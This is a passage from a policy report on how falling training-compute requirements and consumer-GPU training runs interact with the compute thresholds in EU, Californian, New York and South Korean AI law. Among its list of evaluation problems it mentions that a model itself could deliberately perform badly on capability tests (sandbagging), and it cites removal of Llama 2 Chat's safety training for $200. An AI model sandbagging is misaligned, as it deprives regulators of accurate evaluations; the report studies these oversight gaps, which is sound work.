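Ho accepts that scale-dependent gains probably inflated the earlier estimates, including his own. But he calls the extrapolation heroic and doubts that either scale or data fully explains the measured rates. He guesses that methods improve about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×, counting later training stages as well as pre-training. At that rate, they would have improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. He suspects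 that better data, especially text written by stronger models, accounts for much of the difference. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent designs can't easily explain.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts better data and faster code separately. One commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than 40 innovations, and listed methods from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models. A reply on behalf of Gundlach and colleagues noted that their study covers 2012 to 2023 and deliberately leaves out later methods such as Muon.

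Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, the program that matched GPT-2 for one six-hundredth of the original cost. He guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6×, learning algorithms 5×, faster code 2.5× and better data 8×. His figures for algorithms and data together imply a 40-fold saving in FLOP. Estimates of GPT-2's training compute imply a real saving of between 21- and 44-fold, so his split is possible, but the nanochat result doesn't confirm it.

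Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the experiments may even understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. The studies differ widely on the size of the gain, with one reporting 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at only 10^20 FLOP.

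### Evidence from the speedrun and from better text

The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that the ablations missed much of the progress at small scale. Contestants started from a Transformer and achieved a 35-fold gain by June 2026, almost entirely by saving FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues found only a 1.33-fold gain from modernising a Transformer of a few million parameters.

Some of the difference comes from methods invented after 2023, including Muon. But the two sources also differ for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover. Gundlach found that the paper's experiments predict a gain of 2.85 for that period, while the speedrun's history implies 6.77. He suggests that the paper probably missed some innovations and that contestants tuned some of theirs too closely to one benchmark. Methods in the contest can also work together, because each new record builds on the last.

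A 35-fold gain over the contest's first two years would be more than 5× a year. METR traced most of the gain to ideas others had already published, so it is fairer to count from GPT-2's release in 2019, which gives about 1.7× a year.

Neither the speedrun nor the paper's totals include better data. To test its effect, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered by a trained classifier. Patel and Han then compared the models on ten fairly easy tests.

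At 10^19 FLOP, better text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying these gains would give 44, but the newest recipe with the newest text was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, or 1.57× a year. Here, too, multiplying the separate gains greatly overstates the combined gain. The exact split depends on the tests, since the classifier may favour text that resembles multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also tuned mainly the learning rate, so tuning other settings might change the figure for recipes.

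These results make it easier to compare estimates for small budgets:

| Evidence | Training compute | Period | Total gain | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, first version | 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 155× | 1.6× |
| Speedrun | 7 × 10^18 FLOP at the start | 2019–2026 | about 35× | 1.7× |
| Patel and Han | 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | about 15× | 1.6× |
| nanochat compared with GPT-2 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2026 | about 21× | 1.5× |

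The close agreement is partly luck, because the first row includes the switch to Transformers but no improvement in data, the second holds the text fixed, and the last two include better text. The halving time also depends on the dates chosen. Forethought spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets about 13 months, whereas Gundlach's dates give about 18 months. Still, every row is well below the 2.8× a year that Ho and colleagues found, and far below Scher's figures.

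### Whether small budgets get the same gains

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small developers have. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would predict.

Some consumer hardware is already beyond that range. Puro-2B's 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP slightly exceeds the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for a notable model in 2023, so a cluster of gaming cards can benefit from both large scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. A single card training at around 10^19 FLOP gains almost nothing from the Chinchilla correction and less from the Transformer than the cluster does, and a phone gains even less than the single card.

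Both changes are years old, however, and everyone who trains a language model can use them. Future progress for small developers depends on what researchers invent next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the worst case with a simple formula:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

With an algorithm quality of 100 and a compute budget of 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves this developer's capability at 100, but it raises the capability of a developer with a compute budget of 1,000 from 100,000 to 1,000,000. The paper offers this as an extreme case, and the speedrun shows that small runs do keep improving.

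Mixture-of-experts designs come closest to the worst case. Their benefit seems to grow with compute, and they need more memory than gaming cards usually have. Data selection may instead help more when compute is small. Patel and Han think filtering helps small models most, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is better not to filter.

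Small developers can also benefit from large training runs that others paid for. A stronger model can write or filter their training text, as NVIDIA's models did for part of Puro-2B's data. Scher's catch-up rate includes this kind of progress, but experiments that train old and new designs on the same text exclude it. It depends on other developers continuing to train large models and letting small developers use the output.

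The models that Luo and colleagues compared with Puro-2B give a rough check on how fast the compute requirement falls at the scale of a gaming-card cluster. Qwen2-1.5B came out in June 2024. Two years later, the shorter Puro-2B run scored slightly higher with about a sixth of the training compute, which means the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. But YuLan-Mini, released in December 2024, beat both Puro-2B runs with about a quarter of Qwen2-1.5B's compute. The requirement therefore fell much faster between Qwen2-1.5B and YuLan-Mini, and there has been little further progress in this comparison since.

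How soon one card might match a much larger training run depends heavily on the assumed rate. Puro-2B took about 1,300 times as much compute as Lyra-326M, which was trained on a single 8 GB gaming card. If the compute requirement falls by 1.6× a year, a run of Lyra's size would match Puro-2B in about 15 years. At 2.8× it would take about 7 years, and at 16× less than 3. The slowest of these rates best fits the small-budget comparisons, but the newer models in them used at most about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so most of the range between Lyra-326M and Puro-2B is untested.

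## Legal texts: the compute thresholds in force

The compute needed for a given ability falls every year, but a legal threshold stays the same until somebody amends it. The table lists the main thresholds governments had adopted by December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | non-binding, published July 2025 | European Commission, by revising the guidelines |
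| EU AI Act: systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California: SB 53 | 10^26 operations | in force since January 2026 | state legislature |
| New York: RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | state legislature |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | in force since January 2026 | national government, by decree |

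### The EU's lower threshold

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but its definition of them includes no compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

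The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The 10^23 FLOP threshold is a rule of thumb. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and an unusually versatile model can qualify below the threshold.

Puro-2B is below this threshold by a factor of six, but it would have exceeded the 10^22 FLOP that the Commission first proposed. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) gives both figures. The Commission explains that its early examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and non-profits, which had trained them only for research, and it decided that such models did not represent what the Act should cover. Puro-2B also comes from a university laboratory.

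Crossing the lower threshold mostly brings paperwork. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the duties from the official text. The provider, usually the developer, must write technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A team that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from only the first two duties.

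### The EU's upper threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The open-source exemption does not apply to such a model. Its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

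According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, so the duty can arise before training starts. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, but must supply the evidence. Pointing to safeguards is not enough, because the Commission sees them as a way to manage a risk, not as proof that there is none.

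The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A small model with exceptional abilities could therefore come under the stricter rules if the Commission found out about it.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information or access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

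Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

So far, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25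 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026, postponing its rules for high-risk systems (Marcelin, 2026, *AI Act*), but they did not change the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, still gives it as 10^25 FLOP.

### What counts as training compute in the EU

The Commission's two thresholds use different totals. For the 10^23 test, a developer counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's weights. The 10^25 test uses a cumulative total, which covers nearly everything that makes the model more capable before release:

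| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | yes |
| Generating private synthetic text, including any the developer discards | yes |
| Generating synthetic text that is publicly accessible | no |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | no |
| Exploratory experiments and evaluations | no |
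| Recomputing activations to save memory | no |

The exclusion of recomputation matters for gaming cards, because recomputation can add up to a third to the arithmetic of a run and the developer doesn't have to report it. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so FP8 operations count in full even though they are less demanding.

A developer who uses public synthetic text can leave the computation that produced it out of the cumulative total. If NVIDIA had instead generated its 180 billion tokens privately for Puro-2B's developers, the total would include that computation. The Commission makes this distinction because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text.

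Distillation is harder to classify. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a large teacher's training doesn't count toward a small model's total. But the list of exclusions doesn't include running the teacher while the student learns, which for MobileLLM-Pro would take roughly five times as much compute as the model's own main training. The general rule for the cumulative total suggests that this compute should count toward it. Whether it also counts toward the narrower 10^23 test is less clear, though MobileLLM-Pro stays below that threshold either way.

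Developers may estimate the total from the model's parameters and training tokens, or from the speed and running time of their chips. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent. A developer who honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the upper threshold.

Someone who modifies another developer's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 200 times the compute of Puro-2B's entire run. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, a third of the relevant threshold applies instead. Under this test, a person who fine-tunes a leading open model on a few gaming cards takes on none of the provider's duties.

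### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models". According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as one for general use, trained on broad data using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, developers cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

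The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation, so it gives developers less guidance on these than the EU does.

California also sets a revenue threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that some duties apply to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, but most apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) adds that they must send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency agency, and that the Attorney General can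 seek civil penalties for violations.

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, including reporting critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. If cheaper chips let a company with little revenue train a model above 10^26 FLOP, the company would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a risk plan.

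The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to amend the law to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

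New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says a model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, or if a developer spent more than $5 million distilling it from such a model. Distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the two had similar capabilities. Puro-2B would not have qualified even under this version, because its final run cost about one seven-hundredth of $5 million.

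Legislators then brought the law closer to California's. They dropped both the dollar test for models and the distillation route, and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers will have to publish safety protocols. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. It gives rulemaking authority to a new state office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The 10^26 figure is in the statute itself, so changing it would ordinarily take another vote of the legislature.

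Dropping the dollar test removed one way cheaper hardware could have changed what the law covered. At Puro-2B's cost per operation, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $42 million, less than half of New York's original dollar limit. At the rental price of H200s, it would cost about $115 million. The price a developer used could therefore have determined whether a run crossed the limit.

### US federal rules and South Korea

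In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biden's order also covered large computing clusters, whatever their owners trained on them. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. Puro-2B's 96 gaming cards had fast enough links, but their combined peak was about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s in FP8, or about 1/2,500 of the threshold.

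Members of Congress have since drafted bills that could override the state thresholds. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law.

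South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of any system trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must identify and reduce risks throughout its life. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a vote in parliament.

### Known training runs on the same scale

The next table compares the thresholds with some of the training runs described earlier. The figure for Grok 4 is a 2025 outside estimate by Epoch AI. Newer models may have used more compute.

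| Training run or **threshold** | FLOP | Compared with Puro-2B |
|---|---|---|
| nanochat, matching GPT-2 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 1/400 |
| Puro-2B | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1 |
| **EU: general-purpose model** | 10^23 | 6× |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | 22× |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 28× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 200× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10^24 | 400× |
| **EU: systemic risk** | 10^25 | 600× |
| **California, New York and South Korea** | 10^26 | 6,000× |
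| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 30,000× |

No known run on consumer hardware comes near 10^25 FLOP. At the speed of Puro-2B's second phase, its 96 cards would need about 17 years to reach that total and 170 to reach 10^26. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in one year would take about 1,650 cards, even if the larger group lost no extra time to communication.

The same 96 cards could reach the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP in about nine weeks, for roughly $44,000 by Luo and colleagues' accounting. A small laboratory could therefore use gaming cards to train a model that the Commission would treat as general-purpose, and would then have duties on copyright and documentation.

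These texts can't establish whether the thresholds correspond to danger. The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP based on the compute developers typically use to train models with about a billion parameters. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures are evidence of common practice, and the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

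Models on opposite sides of the lower threshold can perform almost equally well. For example, Puro-2B is below it but came close to the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is above it. Nobody would call either model a catastrophic risk, so this comparison is of little use for judging the thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26, where the laws' safety duties begin.

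## Policy analysis: whether cheaper training defeats compute-based oversight

No known training run on gaming cards comes close to 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's safety duties begin. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a model dangerous enough to need oversight could eventually be trained with less compute than the thresholds specify. Policy researchers largely agree on this, but they disagree about how much oversight would remain.

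### How thresholds could fail

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide they need it. He considers an international agreement much stricter than any current law:

- States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
- Owners would have to move their AI chips, except for small clusters, into monitored data centres.
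- Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards and monitor what the chips in data centres are doing.
- States would restrict research that makes the compute limit less effective.
- Each state would let the others verify that it was complying.

Better algorithms would weaken this agreement in two stages. At first, a dangerous model would need less compute than the limit, and governments could respond by lowering the limit. Later, it would need so little that a cluster too small to monitor could train it. Barnett considers the extreme case in which a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model, and he expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at that point.

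Barnett's broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could help to build such a model, for example by automating AI research, and models that somebody could modify to do either. The broader the definition, the sooner some model that meets it will become cheap to train. Barnett gives no date or FLOP figure. He thinks governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it, so he wants them to act early.

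### Why large developers may stay ahead

Cheaper training also helps the companies that regulators already watch. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on compute, f_h converts money into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

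More efficient training lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Greater efficiency also lets every developer get better performance from the same budget, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A new ability should therefore appear first at the largest developers, then at companies with moderate budgets, and finally among individuals, by which time the largest developers will have more powerful models.

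The example in the next table assumes that an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that methods improve 3× a year. It also assumes that the largest developer increases its training compute 4× a year, which Heim and Koessler report as the growth rate since 2010.

| | Today | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the ability | 10^26 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Largest developer's training run | 10^26 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
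| What that run would take with today's methods | 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP |

After three years, the largest developer trains with far more compute than any threshold now in force. But another developer could match the frontier models of three years earlier with about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The thresholds would still cover the most capable models, though they would no longer cover everyone who can match the earlier ones.

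### Absolute and relative danger

Sastry and colleagues write that the damage cheaper training does to compute governance largely depends on "the importance of relative versus absolute capabilities". If a model is dangerous because it can do a particular thing, it stays dangerous when better models exist, and a fixed compute threshold will eventually miss models that can do the same thing. If a model is dangerous mainly because it is more capable than anything others can use to defend themselves, the risk stays with the most advanced models, which thresholds can continue to cover.

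A lead at the frontier protects against some risks better than others. In computer security, a company with a stronger model can find and repair weaknesses before someone with a weaker model exploits them. In biology, a lead may give little protection. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker one.

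Large developers could also lose their lead at tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so better algorithms barely improve the best systems but help weaker ones catch up. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, small developers' models could eventually match the best ones at it.

The two sides also want thresholds for different purposes. For Heim and Koessler, a threshold is a filter that tells regulators which models to examine, and missing a few is tolerable. Barnett's threshold is a ban, which a single missed model could defeat. A ban would also remove the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues rely on, because developers who obeyed it would stop pulling ahead while better algorithms kept helping anyone training in secret.

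Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". The delay between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first cheap copy gives governments a chance to prepare defences, provided that the large developer tests for the ability and reports it. This is a good reason to keep thresholds as an early-warning system, but it gives much less reason to expect them to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

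### Hooker's objection

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker makes a more basic criticism that would apply even if algorithms stopped improving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes her 2024 view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She calls fixed thresholds shortsighted and expects them to fail, partly because a model can become more capable by using extra computation while it is running, which a count of training compute leaves out.

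The small models compared earlier support part of this. YuLan-Mini outscored Qwen2-1.5B with about a quarter of the training compute, although they were released only six months apart. Compute was a poor guide to which model was better. It is more useful when the difference in compute is much larger, such as between a model trained with 10^22 FLOP and one trained with 10^26.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. When a threshold serves only as a first filter, the developer of a harmless model above it has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because nothing triggers an examination unless the regulator can also designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

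Specialised models are the clearest case of low-compute training escaping compute-based oversight. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, according to Sastry and colleagues. They accept that compute governance would be ineffective against such models if the models could cause serious harm, and that trying to cover them could burden harmless research. Heim and Koessler say AI tools for biology generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. They are unsure whether a special threshold for biology makes sense, because so many laboratories could exceed it and because data quality matters more than it does for general-purpose models.

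### When one gaming card could be enough

The following calculation puts dates on Barnett's extreme case. At the median speed of 238 TFLOP/s that Luo and colleagues measured in the first phase of Puro-2B's training, one RTX 5090 performs about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 1,330 times as much. If the requirement falls by a constant factor each year, the waiting time is:

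years = log(compute needed today ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The table applies this to one card and to the 96 cards from Puro-2B's second phase, which together could perform about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Each figure is a calculation, not a forecast, of how many years would pass before the work fits into one year on that hardware.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | 10^25 FLOP, one card | 10^26 FLOP, one card | 10^25 FLOP, 96 cards | 10^26 FLOP, 96 cards |
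|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 17.7 years | 23.4 years | 7.0 years | 12.7 years |
| 3× | 6.5 years | 8.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 60× | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |

The slowest rate is close to the rate found in the small-budget comparisons. The fastest is Scher's weighted average for catch-up progress, though Scher forecast a lower rate for the following year.

The table begins with 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP because laws use those numbers, not because anyone has shown that models become dangerous there. If a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, one card would need another 5.7 years of progress at the slowest rate, 2.1 years at the middle rate and about 7 months at the fastest.

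These dates are too early because the card has too little memory. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a year of computation on one card would be enough to train a model with about 8 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model's training state would take up 126 GB, four times the card's memory. Schultheis and Alistarh have shown how to run training steps for a model of nearly that size on a card with less memory, but the card then computes more slowly than it does with a model that fits in its memory.

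It is harder to know whether a model that small could have the required abilities. By the same rule, 10^25 FLOP suits a model with about 290 billion parameters. The calculation assumes that better methods could give a model with 8 billion parameters all the abilities of the larger one. Ho and colleagues warned that their measurements of past progress are not compelling evidence for this assumption.

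Better chips would bring the dates forward. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance per dollar of GPUs used in machine learning doubles about every two years. If gaming cards became faster at that rate, the wait for 10^25 FLOP on one card would shrink from 17.7 years to under 10 at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, and from 6.5 years to 5 at the middle rate.

Small runs may also not benefit from the same improvements as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past gains grew with scale, and a single card running for a year provides only a little under half the compute used for Puro-2B. If future gains also favour large runs, the slowest row is the most relevant for a single card, and even that row may be optimistic. A cluster of gaming cards is a more immediate concern, though a university or company running 96 of them is much easier to find than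 someone with a single gaming PC.

### Whether home pre-training is the main gap

Someone who wants a capable model at home can download and run one instead of training it, because many companies publish their models' weights. Millie 2 has 177 billion parameters and runs on a phone, while the largest model that could fit on a recent phone during training has about 375 million. Even DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

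*The Closing Window* treats the release of a dangerous model as one of the hardest problems to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Once thousands of people have copied them, no government could prove that every copy was gone.

Fine-tuning widens the gap in compute-based oversight, because changing a finished model usually takes around 1 per cent of the compute used to pre-train it, according to Heim and Koessler. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. The EU's rules for people who modify models apply only to changes that use much more compute, and no practical threshold could cover every project this small.

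Distillation also gives small models abilities that their own training compute doesn't reflect. Someone has to train a large model first, so cheaper training only partly explains a distilled model's abilities.

Using more compute to run a finished model can also make it more capable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including fine-tuning and better prompting, can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. That equals 1.5 to 2.7 years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. In *The Closing Window*, however, Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on a very large cluster, that cluster may already be monitored.

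For now, home pre-training is the slowest way to get a capable model and produces the weakest one. Open weights are a bigger gap in compute-based oversight. Home training would become the main gap if developers stopped publishing strong models or if governments banned large training runs, as in Barnett's agreement. Until then, regulators can do more by examining large models before their developers release them, and compute thresholds are still good at identifying those developers. Any resulting limits on release would hurt outside researchers and small companies, who can study and adapt a model freely only if they have its weights.

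### Lowering or indexing the thresholds

The obvious response to better algorithms is to lower the thresholds at the same rate, but safety rules written for the largest companies would then eventually apply to university laboratories. If methods improve 3× a year, the EU would have to reduce its upper threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP in a little over four years to keep covering models of the same ability. Puro-2B's 96 cards could perform 10^23 FLOP in about nine weeks.

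Even if the thresholds stay the same, more models will exceed them as developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Regulators would have to examine many of these models, and a lower threshold would cover still more. Ansari cites one researcher's warning that limits low enough to stop attacks with miniature AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

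Heim and Koessler argue that the rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because models with a given ability may become less dangerous as defences improve, or testing may show that earlier fears about them were exaggerated. They also see a reason to raise thresholds, because cheaper training brings more small developers under rules that they can't easily afford to follow.

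Regulators could instead index the threshold to the largest known training run. Heim and Koessler give the example of setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25, five times the EU's. It would rise automatically as the largest runs grew, which would keep the number of regulated developers manageable.

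Indexing a threshold to the largest training runs means regulating by relative rather than absolute danger. If those runs grow 4× a year and methods improve 3×, the threshold rises fourfold each year while the compute needed for a fixed ability falls to a third, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 12. A threshold that falls with algorithmic progress keeps covering that ability but applies to more and more developers. No single threshold can avoid both problems, so Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

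### Rules based on what a model can do

A rule based on capability would apply however little compute a model took, which makes it the most direct answer to cheaper training. It would also be much harder to enforce. Heim and Koessler list several difficulties:

- Nobody can test a model before it exists.
- Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result.
- A failed test does not prove that the model lacks an ability.
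- A company, or possibly the model itself, could deliberately perform badly. Researchers call this sandbagging.
- Checking a company's results takes expertise that few regulators have.

They therefore want to use compute to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. This is sensible for large developers, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below the compute threshold, because nobody would be obliged to test it.

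Another option is to measure effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. If an older design would need four times GPT-4's training compute to match a new model's performance, the new model's effective compute is four times GPT-4's. In principle, this adjustment would cancel out algorithmic progress, but the result depends on which test is used to compare performance, and outsiders would need a company's private research data to check it. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal safety policies but not for regulation.

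### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a measure between compute and capability tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, proposes comparing models by their perplexity, or prediction error, at the end of pre-training. Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same perplexity with half the compute, a perplexity limit would still apply, but a compute limit might not.

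OpenAI also published measurements for 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these measurements come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

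Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when the figure reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

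Sam Altman and Greg Brockman widened the proposal a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Because human ability is nearly fixed, these limits are closer to absolute than a threshold indexed to the largest training run.

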